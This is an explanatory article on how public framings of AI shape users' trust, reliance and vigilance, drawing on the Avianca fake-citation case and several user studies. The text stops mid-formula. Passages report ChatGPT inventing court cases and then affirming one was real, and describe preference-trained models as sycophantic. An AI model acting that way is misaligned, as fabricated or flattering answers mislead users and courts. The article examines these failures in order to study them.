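# How public explanations of AI behavior shape users' trust and vigilance

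## What are people told about AI, and what should a good explanation do for them?

Public explanations of artificial intelligence (AI) are short accounts by experts, companies and journalists of what systems such as ChatGPT are and why they behave as they do. Most concern large language models (LLMs), which developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Different writers call an LLM autocomplete, statistics, a mirror of human writing, a character, or an agent with goals. Each of these is a framing, a short account of what an AI system is that encourages some expectations and discourages others.

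People rely on framings partly because fuller explanations are hard to find. The University of Washington's *UW researchers answer common questions about language models like ChatGPT* (2024) described news articles as focused on the latest advances and corporate quarrels, and research papers as too technical for the public.

A framing can affect behavior by changing a person's mental model, the picture of a system they use to predict what it will do. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, argue that people with a more accurate mental model are more likely to use an AI correctly, and that a wrong one can lead them to rely on it too much or too little. They also distinguish the beliefs people hold before using an AI from those they form by using it. Public explanations can presumably influence the earlier beliefs most.

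### How developers build a chatbot

Training starts with text prediction. Developers give the model a passage with the next token (a word or fragment of a word) hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have given that token a slightly higher probability.

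Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made short videos explaining LLMs to the public for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. One script uses the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a trained model might complete with "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". The model picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the process to write whole paragraphs. Because it can pick different words each time, the same question can produce different answers. According to the script, the training text amounts to hundreds of gigabytes or more, which would take a person thousands of years to read.

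At this stage, the training program checks the model's predictions only against the text, not against facts about the world. The model learns facts only to the extent that they help it predict the text.

People then compare or rate the model's answers, and further training on this feedback makes answers of the favored kind more likely. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson from their online course on chatbots, Bergstrom and West describe this as teaching machines what humans want to hear. They grant that a pure text predictor could not simulate conversation nearly as well, but add that models trained on people's preferences become sycophantic because people like agreement and praise.

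Developers also train models on problems whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests or doing a calculation with a known answer. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. The standard is now success at the task, whereas earlier in training it was resemblance to human writing.

Tools let a chatbot take actions. The model still only produces text, but developers wrap it in a program that detects requests written in an agreed format, such as a request to search the web or run code. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. When the text starts with a goal and this cycle repeats enough times, the result is an AI agent, which can repair software or book a trip with little supervision.

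### One invented court case, five framings

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and then asked for supporting case law. The ChatGPT of early 2023 could not look anything up, but it made up cases, and Schwartz's firm cited them to the court.

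Six of the opinions do not exist. The best known, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, has a docket number and the names of real judges. It starts as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and becomes, without explanation, Anish Varghese's claim over an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Such inventions, which the AI field calls hallucinations, still reach the courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has logged 2,334 cases. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models, but the count alone can't show whether models improved or lawyers checked more. By Charlotin's description, it mostly covers decisions in which a court found or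 implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses whatever nobody caught. A fictitious citation also doesn't prove that AI was involved. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes an English prosecutor's record that cited a nonexistent *R v J*. The prosecutor called it an error for a real case with a similar name, and the court did not explain how it arose.

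The same event looks different under each framing.

| Framing | What the system is | What happened with *Varghese* |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | It continues text with words that are likely to come next. | ChatGPT continued a request for a case with the kind of words that usually follow one, and a well-formed citation came out. |
| Statistics | It is only a mathematical model of patterns in data. | ChatGPT reproduced the patterns of legal citations (party names, volume numbers, courts) without any record of which combinations are real. |
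| Mirror | It reflects back what people have written, including the user's own words. | Schwartz's own argument came back to him in the style of the court opinions in the training text. |
| Persona | The user is talking to a character that the model has learned to produce. | ChatGPT produced a knowledgeable legal researcher, and a character like that has a case ready when someone asks for one. |
| Agent | It pursues goals and chooses actions to reach them. | ChatGPT was trying to satisfy the request and, having no real case to offer, made one up. |

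Schwartz had none of these in mind. He testified that he had taken ChatGPT for something "like a super search engine". Search engines don't make up cases, so a missing case could have innocent explanations: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." His testimony illustrates how people's mental models can lead them to explain away a warning sign. But it is weak evidence that Schwartz did so, because he had an incentive to plead ignorance and Judge Castel did not believe all of it. Castel found that Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet, and concluded that he had acted in bad faith.

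The court record also shows how freely people mix framings. Castel wrote that when Schwartz asked for cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up", which comes close to describing it as an agent. In a later declaration, Schwartz said ChatGPT had been "simply responding to language prompts" without regard for truth, which is closer to describing it as autocomplete.

Product design also frames AI for users. Bergstrom and West, who call LLMs "autocomplete systems", describe the chat window as a marketing masterstroke because it presents a text predictor as a conversation partner and changes what people expect of it. Chen and colleagues collected contrasting examples from public discourse. A *New York Times* article called language models "prediction machines", while the website of the companionship app Replika advertised an AI companion "who cares".

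### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to sort accounts like these. He first proposed the idea in 1971 and developed it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) explains it plainly. An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical structure. An observer taking the design stance relies on knowing how the thing is designed. For example, a driver expects the car to slow when she presses the brake pedal, and need not know how the brakes work. An observer taking the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to the thing and predicts that it will act on them.

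The choice of stance is largely a practical matter. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) observes that physical properties are enough to explain a piece of wood, while explaining people and animals usually requires intentions. People also slide into the intentional stance when a machine stops working as expected, as in "the chainsaw doesn't want to start!" If that habit carries over to chatbots, people will use words like "lied" and "complied" precisely when a chatbot fails.

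Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers such talk harmless when someone says that a phone thinks it is in the car park, because everyone understands the shorthand and no one asks the device to do better next time. This defense is weaker for chatbots, since a user can ask one to do better and get a polite reply. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes, drawing on earlier work on role play, that human terms are safer when the speaker applies them to a part the model is playing. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance toward chatbots as a misconception and a source of danger, but grants that it has made them popular.

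Dennett did not think the lowest level of description was always the best. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) retells his thought experiment about Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. Dennett argued that if they never saw people as having beliefs and desires, they would miss objective patterns in human behavior. So a complete mathematical account of a chatbot would not, by itself, rule out an account in terms of goals. Whether chatbots show such patterns is an empirical question.

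The statistics framing is closest to the physical stance, although a strictly physical account would describe electric charge in chips. The autocomplete and mirror framings belong with the design stance because they let people predict the output from what the system does with its input, without assuming it has beliefs. The agent framing applies the intentional stance to the system itself. The persona framing applies the design stance to the model, which produces characters, and the intentional stance to whichever character it is producing.

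Chen and colleagues based their three videos on Dennett's stances, which divide explanations a little differently from the five framings. Their machine video represents the physical stance. It explains next-word prediction and the statistics of language, so it combines the autocomplete and statistics framings. Their tool video, on what LLMs are useful for, represents the design stance and matches none of the five framings closely. The companion video represents the intentional stance. It mixes the persona framing ("a unique personality") with claims that LLMs understand and care about the user, which go well beyond saying that a system has goals. No video presents an LLM as a mirror.

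Dennett's stances are tools for prediction, which suggests testing framings of AI by how well they help users predict its behavior. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the standard legal databases. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a search engine would take that as confirmation, but someone who thinks of it as autocomplete should have expected a yes whether or not the case was real, since everything earlier in the conversation treated it as real. The persona framing leads to the same prediction because a researcher who has just handed over a case tends to stand by it. The agent framing leads to no prediction until the goal is specified, since an agent aiming at accuracy would admit the case was fake, while an agent aiming at approval might not. Still, the autocomplete,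 persona and agent framings all give users some reason to doubt that asking the chatbot counts as checking.

### Trust, reliance, calibration and vigilance

Trust is how dependable a person says or feels a system is, while reliance is how often the person acts on its output. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as an action. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as accepting vulnerability to another party and reliance as following that party's advice.

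People's trust in an AI system doesn't always match their reliance on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or may trust it highly just because it tends to agree with them. Researchers therefore need to measure trust and reliance separately. Chen and colleagues measured trust by asking people to rate their trust in LLM outputs from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, they measured reliance by counting how often people's answers to factual questions matched those of a fictitious AI system called Theta.

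Neither measure shows calibration, which means relying on an AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. User A accepts 90% of all answers. User B is more distrustful and accepts 60%. User C accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 48 | 72 |
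| Right answers discarded | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong answers discarded | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 56 | 84 |

Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and discarding a right one is under-reliance. Because B is more distrustful, B accepts six fewer wrong answers than A but also discards 24 more right ones. B is no better than A at telling right answers from wrong ones, because each user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. Only C is calibrated, and only C makes more correct decisions than the 80 a user would make by accepting every answer.

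The last row of the table counts both kinds of mistake equally, but in practice they rarely do equal harm. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as discarding a right one. A's total harm is then 18*k* + 8 and B's is 12*k* + 32, so B does less harm than A when *k* is greater than 4. For a lawyer who could be sanctioned for a single invented case, *k* is surely higher than that. So distrust can be sensible for someone who cannot tell good answers from bad. But C's total is 8*k* + 8, which is lower than A's or B's whatever *k* is. An explanation that only lowers trust moves people from A toward B, whereas one that shows them where errors are likely could move them toward C.

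Calibration also has a looser sense that is easy to confuse with this one. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report that trust calibration is usually defined as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. By that definition, a user who believes a chatbot is right 80% of the time, when it is, has perfectly calibrated trust. Yet if that user accepts 80 out of 100 answers at random, they will on average accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones, because they know the overall error rate but not which answers to doubt.

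Benk and Sokol themselves object that any such measure needs someone who knows the correct answer. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter, gets a correct reply, follows it and is hurt in a storm because the path has no shelter. There is a correct answer about which path is shorter, but there may not be one about which to take, given the weather, the risk and the option of turning back. The 100-answer example therefore suits court citations, which either exist or do not, but is of little use when a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage.

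Experiments also differ in which answers they count. The table counts every answer, while *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only those on which the user first disagreed with the AI, and measures whether the user then switched. It leaves out the other answers because people who already knew the answer will agree with a correct AI without relying on it. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that scored only final decisions and ten that also considered the user's first opinion, so two figures for "over-reliance" may not be comparable. They also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, often on tasks far from their own expertise, so it is hard to say how a lawyer or a doctor would have behaved.

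Vigilance means both watching for signs of error or misconduct and acting on them. Schwartz could not find *Varghese*, which was a sign of error, but he did nothing about it. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, looked at none of the cited cases. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases, could not find most of them, and told the court, listing seven by name.

Vigilance also differs from distrust. User B rejects 40 answers, but rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, so there is no sign that B checked any of them. C's better score may come from vigilance in checking the answers or from already knowing the subject. When an AI system has tools, vigilance also includes checking what it did, because it can delete a file or send an email before anyone has an answer to judge.

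### What an explanation could change

The first test of an explanation is whether it improves people's calibration. A good explanation should widen the gap between how often people accept an AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Researchers can measure this gap directly in experiments where they know which answers are wrong.

Another outcome is whether people report failures. A user who discards a false citation protects only herself, but if she tells the company, her employer or a regulator, she may protect people who are less careful, much as Avianca's lawyers did when they wrote to the court. To report a problem, people have to notice it, consider it a failure and think that somebody ought to answer for it. The same framing might therefore encourage checking and discourage reporting. A user who thinks of a chatbot as autocomplete may check every citation but see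 nothing worth reporting when she finds a false one, because she expects autocomplete to invent things. That is a guess, but an experiment could test it.

The remaining outcome, and the hardest to score, is policy attitudes, meaning what people want governments to do about AI. Researchers can check whether a chatbot's answer about a court case is right, but they have no comparable way to check how much regulation a person ought to want. An experiment can therefore show that a framing raises or lowers support for a law without showing that people have become better informed.

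## What do people already believe about AI, and do those beliefs go with trust?

People already have some picture of AI when someone explains it to them. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans to finish the sentence "AI is like ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month through the survey site Prolific, in 12 of the months from May 2023 to August 2024. After discarding 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to cluster similar answers, then merged the clusters by hand into 20 common metaphors.

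The table shows ten of the 20 metaphors. Its last column shows how much higher or lower people who used each metaphor scored on a five-point trust scale, after adjusting for the other things the researchers measured.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Trend, 2023–24 | Link with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | no clear change | none |
| Brain | 10% | no clear change | +0.15 |
| Search engine | 9% | falling | −0.10 |
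| Assistant | 8% | rising | none |
| Computer | 7% | falling | none |
| Mirror | 4% | falling | −0.17 |
| Teacher | 3% | rising | none |
| Friend | 2% | rising | none |
| God | 1% | rising | +0.16 |
| Thief | 0.5% | no clear change | −0.60 |

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who took ChatGPT for a "super search engine", had plenty of company.

Of the five framings, only the mirror is named among the 20 groups, and that group is mixed. It includes a "distorted mirror" but also a mimic that has learned which words go together, which is closer to autocomplete. One participant described AI as a computer that predicts the next word without understanding, but answers like that did not form their own group, and no group matched the statistics framing. Friends, teachers and assistants are characters, as in the persona framing, but someone who says AI is like a friend is comparing the AI itself to a friend,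 not thinking of a model that produces a friendly character. "Robot" (8%) is perhaps the closest to the agent framing, though many of those answers mention no goals.

### Scoring a metaphor for human-likeness

To track how human-like the metaphors were, Cheng and colleagues used AnthroScore, a measure that Cheng had developed earlier with other researchers. It relies on RoBERTa, an older language model that estimates which word belongs in a gap. The program hides the word "AI" in a sentence and compares the probability of a human pronoun in its place with the probability of "it":

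*A* = log [ (*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it) ]

In "AI is a teacher", replacing "AI" with "he" or "she" gives a much more natural sentence than replacing it with "it". If RoBERTa gave "he" a probability of 0.4, "she" 0.3 and "it" 0.07 (invented numbers), the two human pronouns together would be 10 times as probable as "it", and the score, the natural logarithm of that ratio, would be about 2.3. For "AI is a calculator", the probabilities might be 0.02 for the human pronouns together and 0.6 for "it", which gives a score of about −3.4. Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if its score was above zero.

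The score depends on the kind of noun people choose, which is only a rough guide to what they believe. "Thief" counts as human-like, although people who use it are mostly complaining about plagiarism and lost jobs. Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by comparing it with lists of words that earlier research had tied to those qualities. These scores can be badly wrong for single answers. "It grinds my gears", for example, was scored as warm. Averages over a thousand answers a month should be more reliable.

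Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%, and the metaphors portrayed AI as 41% warmer and 8% less competent on average. Each month brought new participants, so the trend doesn't show individuals changing their minds. The paper describes its samples as nationally representative, but its monthly breakdown shows the share of white participants falling from 73.8% in the first month to 61.1% by April 2024, and non-white participants used more human-like metaphors. This shift might explain a little of the rise in such metaphors, but probably not most of it.

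### How far metaphors predict trust

Participants rated their trust in AI by saying how much they agreed that it would produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe to use. This attitude is broader than trust in a chatbot's answers. Participants also rated how willing they were to adopt AI, for example to depend on its decisions or share their feelings with it.

Cheng and colleagues then added predictors in steps. Demographics, survey month and familiarity with AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the same steps raised the figure from 10% to 18%. More than half of each total comes from the first step, although the paper's abstract attributes all of it to the metaphors and scores. The metaphors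 and scores are still informative, since together they nearly double the variation explained, but about four fifths remains unexplained.

Trust was most strongly linked to warmth and competence. It was 1.26 points higher at the top of the warmth scale than at the bottom. The difference was 1.23 points for competence and only 0.24 for human-likeness. The friend, teacher and assistant metaphors all went with higher trust when the researchers analyzed them without these scores. Those links disappeared once warmth and competence were included, which is why the table shows none for these three metaphors. Women's metaphors were more human-like than men's, but women trusted AI less, which is another reason to doubt that human-likeness increases trust much by itself.

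Some of the link between metaphors and trust is probably circular, because some metaphors already express trust or distrust. Someone who wrote "AI is like a trusted professor because it always has the right answer" had already stated their trust before answering the questions about it. Calling AI a "thief" likewise expresses distrust. Only the mirror result here bears directly on one of the five framings, and the difference is small. People who called AI a mirror scored 0.17 points lower on trust and were about as willing as others to adopt it. They may well have been sceptical of AI before they chose the metaphor.

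### Intelligence, feelings and taking advice

The term "human-like" covers at least two beliefs, that a system can think and that it can feel. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined these beliefs separately in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, and measured what people did as well as what they said. In July and August 2024, 410 US adults rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten related to intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and ten to what psychologists call experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

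Participants also rated how likely ChatGPT was to be conscious. Of these participants, 43% chose the lowest rating, meaning that it clearly has no conscious experiences. The other 57% allowed at least some chance, though often a small one. The median rating was 6 out of 100. In a July 2023 survey that used the same question, only 33% had chosen the lowest rating. So belief in ChatGPT's consciousness was, if anything, lower in 2024, at the end of a period in which Cheng and colleagues found that human-like metaphors became more common. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples differed. Still, the contrast is a reason not to read "AI is like a friend" as a belief that AI has an inner life.

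For the behavioral part, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. This advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Switching didn't improve their accuracy on average, because exactly one of the two answers was right and both sources were about equally accurate. The experiment therefore measures reliance but provides little evidence about calibration.

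People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed more feelings to it took its advice slightly less often. The second link only just reached statistical significance in the planned test (p = 0.042), although a Bayesian analysis supported both links. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. They add that the pattern could differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where people might see a capacity for emotion as a qualification.

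This split matters because the framings encourage different beliefs. The agent framing encourages people to believe that AI plans and chooses, which are both on the intelligence list. Advertisements for companion apps encourage people to believe that it has feelings. The autocomplete and statistics framings discourage both beliefs.

### When stated trust and behavior part

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet they did not take its advice more often; that correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10. The Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether there was a slight negative link or none, but the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one.

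In this experiment, switching had a correlation of 0.41 with general trust in ChatGPT's advice and 0.58 with trust in its advice on the quiz. But general trust accounts for only about 17% of the variation in switching (0.41 squared), so a third belief could easily be correlated with trust but not with switching.

It is less certain why consciousness should be such a belief. Colombatto and colleagues point out that attributing consciousness combines attributing intelligence and attributing feelings, which have opposite effects on advice-taking and may cancel out. People may also express more trust than they act on. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to everything, which would link their ratings to each other but not to a choice between Colombia and Germany. The two questions also differ in scope, since someone can think well of ChatGPT overall and still doubt its knowledge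 of geography. Consistent with this, the link between consciousness and trust was weaker for the quiz (0.11) than for ChatGPT's advice in general.

The task can also change how much people trust the same system. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) reports an experiment in which 179 business informatics students each did four tasks with GPT-3.5. Two were "computer-like" (coding and searching for information) and two were "human-like" (discussing a mental health problem and a moral question). During the human-like tasks, students rated the chatbot as more capable of feeling (by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale) and slightly more capable of thought (by 0.13) than during the computer-like ones, but they trusted it less (by 0.16).

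Students who saw more thought and feeling in the chatbot tended to trust it more, which offset a little of the drop in trust. The drop seems to come from the task, because people apparently doubt that a chatbot is suited to moral or emotional questions, however much of a mind it appears to have. Yet people may want warmth from a chatbot in the tasks where they trust it least. In another of the chapter's experiments, 63% of participants preferred a more human-like design for a chatbot that gives mental health advice, compared with 30% for one that controls heating and lights.

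### How accurate people think AI is

The link between attributed intelligence and advice-taking suggests that how much people rely on AI depends more on their beliefs about its competence than on their beliefs about its inner life. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) came closer to testing this directly in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In seven experiments, with 52 to 113 participants each, they compared how people judge humans and machines that behave identically.

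In the basic version, participants watched another person and a "robot" decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the decision-maker seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices by the same rules, so the two were equally accurate and fast. Five of the experiments used such ratings to compare a machine with a person.

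| Label for the machine | Task | Machine's perceived confidence | Person's perceived confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, with human-like timing | Finding a pattern | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Robot, with machine-like timing | Finding a pattern | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Computer algorithm | Finding a pattern | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Computer algorithm | Comparing populations | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Computer algorithm | Naming the emotion in a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

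The gap appeared whether the machine was a pictured robot or an unpictured "computer algorithm". This is some evidence that plain technical language does not by itself stop people overrating AI. It is only loosely relevant to the statistics framing, though, because participants were given a label and no explanation of how the algorithm worked. There was no overall gap for emotions, where people may expect less of machines.

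In another experiment, participants made the choices themselves and then received advice. Their odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from an algorithm as when it came from a person, although both advisers were equally accurate.

In the remaining experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both then performed equally well, at about 65%, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). Because the researchers controlled the records, this is evidence that beliefs about a system's accuracy change how people read its later answers. An explanation that includes a system's error rate might therefore have an effect that an account of its inner workings does not, but participants in this experiment learned about accuracy by watching the algorithms perform, not by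 being told a number.

Participants interpreted fast answers as confident, so a chatbot that answers quickly may seem confident for that reason alone. In the experiments that showed a gap in perceived confidence, the gap was largest at the start and shrank as people watched, which suggests that much of it came from what people already believed. However, Colombatto and Fleming planned most of these experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when ChatGPT was new and fewer people had seen a chatbot fail.

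In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 whether they agreed with statements about AI errors.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer from AI might be wrong | 74.4% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| I have seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real | 53.3% | 24.7% | 22.0% |
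| I have heard that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up | 46.6% | 23.5% | 29.9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | 18.0% | 31.1% | 50.9% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | 14.9% | 36.4% | 48.7% |
| If AI is connected to the internet, it never makes things up | 8.6% | 23.7% | 67.6% |

Most people know that AI makes mistakes, but they are less sure when it makes them. Only about half rejected the idea that a good prompt guarantees a true answer. Someone who believes a good prompt guarantees this may well check other people's AI output but not her own.

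Respondents to the same survey were divided about AI's agency, with 41.5% agreeing and 33.3% disagreeing that generative AI "can only do what humans tell them to do". Only 22.3% thought it could make the right decisions without human supervision, yet 65.3% wanted it held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. Many people evidently have a low opinion of AI's judgment but still talk about holding it responsible, as they normally would an agent.

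Most Americans agree that a definitive answer from AI might be wrong, but people can believe this and still expect AI to be right too often. People generally overestimate the accuracy of LLM output, according to UC Irvine (2025). *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines the calibration gap as the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. If a model's internal probabilities give its answers a 70% chance of being right and users give them a 90% chance, the gap is 20 points.

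Steyvers and colleagues also measure a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. This is closer to calibration in the stricter sense, and lowering users' confidence in every answer from 90% to 70% would not narrow the gap. UC Irvine reports that Steyvers thinks LLMs could, with some changes, give explanations that help users judge uncertainty. Those explanations would be about particular answers, whereas a public explanation describes the system as a whole and seems better suited to correcting people's general level of confidence.

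### Would changing a belief change trust?

Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot support conclusions about cause, so the lower trust among people who call AI a mirror does not show that experts should call it one. People may pick a warm metaphor because they already like and trust AI, or good experiences with AI may produce both the trust and the metaphor. The researchers adjusted for familiarity with AI, but they measured it by asking which of eight well-known names in AI people had heard of or used, so they learned little about how well the tools had worked for them.

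Hearing a metaphor from an expert also differs from thinking of it oneself. The listener may not believe it, or may forget it the next time a chatbot is helpful. If she accepts it, it may change several beliefs at once. An autocomplete explanation would presumably lower both the intelligence and the feelings that people attribute to ChatGPT. If the links that Colombatto and colleagues found were causal, attributing less intelligence to ChatGPT would make people take its advice less often, while attributing weaker feelings to it would make them take its advice more often. Ratings of its feelings already average only 12 out of 100, so they have little room to fall, and the likely net result is less advice-taking. This forecast doesn't tell us whether people's trust would better match ChatGPT's reliability.

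Random assignment addresses the problem of whether belief or trust came first, because people's earlier views of AI don't affect which explanation they hear. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to videos that presented AI as a machine, a tool or a companion.

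## Does describing AI differently change how people use it?

A five-minute video can change what people believe about LLMs, but whether it changes how they use them is much less clear. Chen and colleagues tested beliefs in November 2024 and reliance in August 2025. Their participants were US adults on Prolific who didn't work in computer science and hadn't studied it.

The three videos share a narrator, most of an introduction and an account of how LLMs learn from data. They differ mainly in one section, which covers next-word prediction in the machine video, practical uses and tips in the tool video, and LLMs as friends in the companion video. The LLM is also pictured as a robot in the companion video and as a labeled box in the other two, so any effect of the companion video could come partly from the robot.

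### What the videos did to people's beliefs

In the first experiment, 470 people watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated LLMs on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups based on which ones people rated similarly. The group they call "emotional" also includes having intentions and free will, which are closer to the agent framing than to feelings.

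| Average rating of LLMs (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. Its script refers to five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers excluded those five, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what they had heard. The effect reappeared in the second experiment, with new participants.

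The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings. Their viewers gave LLMs an average of about 2.4 across all 40 capacities, almost the same as people who saw no video. This is evidence against the idea that explaining AI as autocomplete makes it seem less intelligent, since the cognitive ratings were high enough to drop noticeably.

Viewers of the machine video, which explained next-word prediction, felt more positive about LLMs than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48) and were more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). An expert who explains next-word prediction to dampen enthusiasm for LLMs may increase it instead.

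Among the four groups, trust was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). Only the difference between these two was reliable, so it isn't clear whether the tool video raised trust or the companion video lowered it. The people who credited LLMs with the most intelligence and feeling did not trust the models' output the most.

### A test with contradictory answers

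For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 people, excluding anyone who used LLMs more than twice a week. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. They saw a ready-made reply of about 100 words from Theta, the fictitious AI system, alongside each question.

The task came from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which used questions based on two *National Geographic Kids* books of odd facts. It kept the 12 questions that fewer than half of its pilot participants got right. People's own guesses were therefore usually wrong, so they had good reason to want help.

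Chen and colleagues varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether its explanation contradicted the answer, which made four types of reply. Each participant saw two replies of each type. One question was whether people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a Jamaican city that sank in an earthquake in 1692.

| | Right answer (yes) | Wrong answer (no) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Divers can explore parts of the city. | The water is too deep for recreational divers. |
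| Contradictory | Diving is possible, the government has banned it completely, and tour companies offer dives. | Ash and coral bury the site, which is a popular diving spot open all year. |

This design separates whether an answer is right from whether its explanation is consistent, which were linked in the original experiment. When Kim and colleagues collected explanations from ChatGPT, three of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves and none of the 12 for right answers did. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%), but the experiment couldn't test how they would treat a right answer with a contradictory explanation.

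Chen and colleagues found that people were wary of contradictions in general. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its reply was consistent and 62% when it was contradictory. They also spent longer on contradictory replies (77 seconds versus 57) and more often wrote a follow-up question (43% versus 22%).

The video made almost no difference to overall reliance. The table gives the share of Theta's answers that each group followed.

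| Video | Answers followed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

People who had watched the machine video followed 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all four groups (which implies about 64% in the other three). They also followed slightly more of the consistent answers, 87% compared with 85% across all groups, so their overall reliance stayed the same. The machine video seems to have made people more selective without making them more distrustful.

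That is a form of vigilance, which is encouraging for the autocomplete framing, but the effect is modest and comes from one experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the 57% figure runs from 50% to 63%.

### Why more caution did not mean more right answers

Being warier of contradictory answers did not help people get more questions right. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues report that participants answered 45.1% of questions correctly when Theta's reply was consistent and 44.9% when it was contradictory. Someone who accepted everything Theta said would have scored 50%.

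The arithmetic explains why. For any set of answers, let *p* be the share that are right, *r* the share of the right ones that a person follows, and *w* the share of the wrong ones that she follows. Each question has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one:

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

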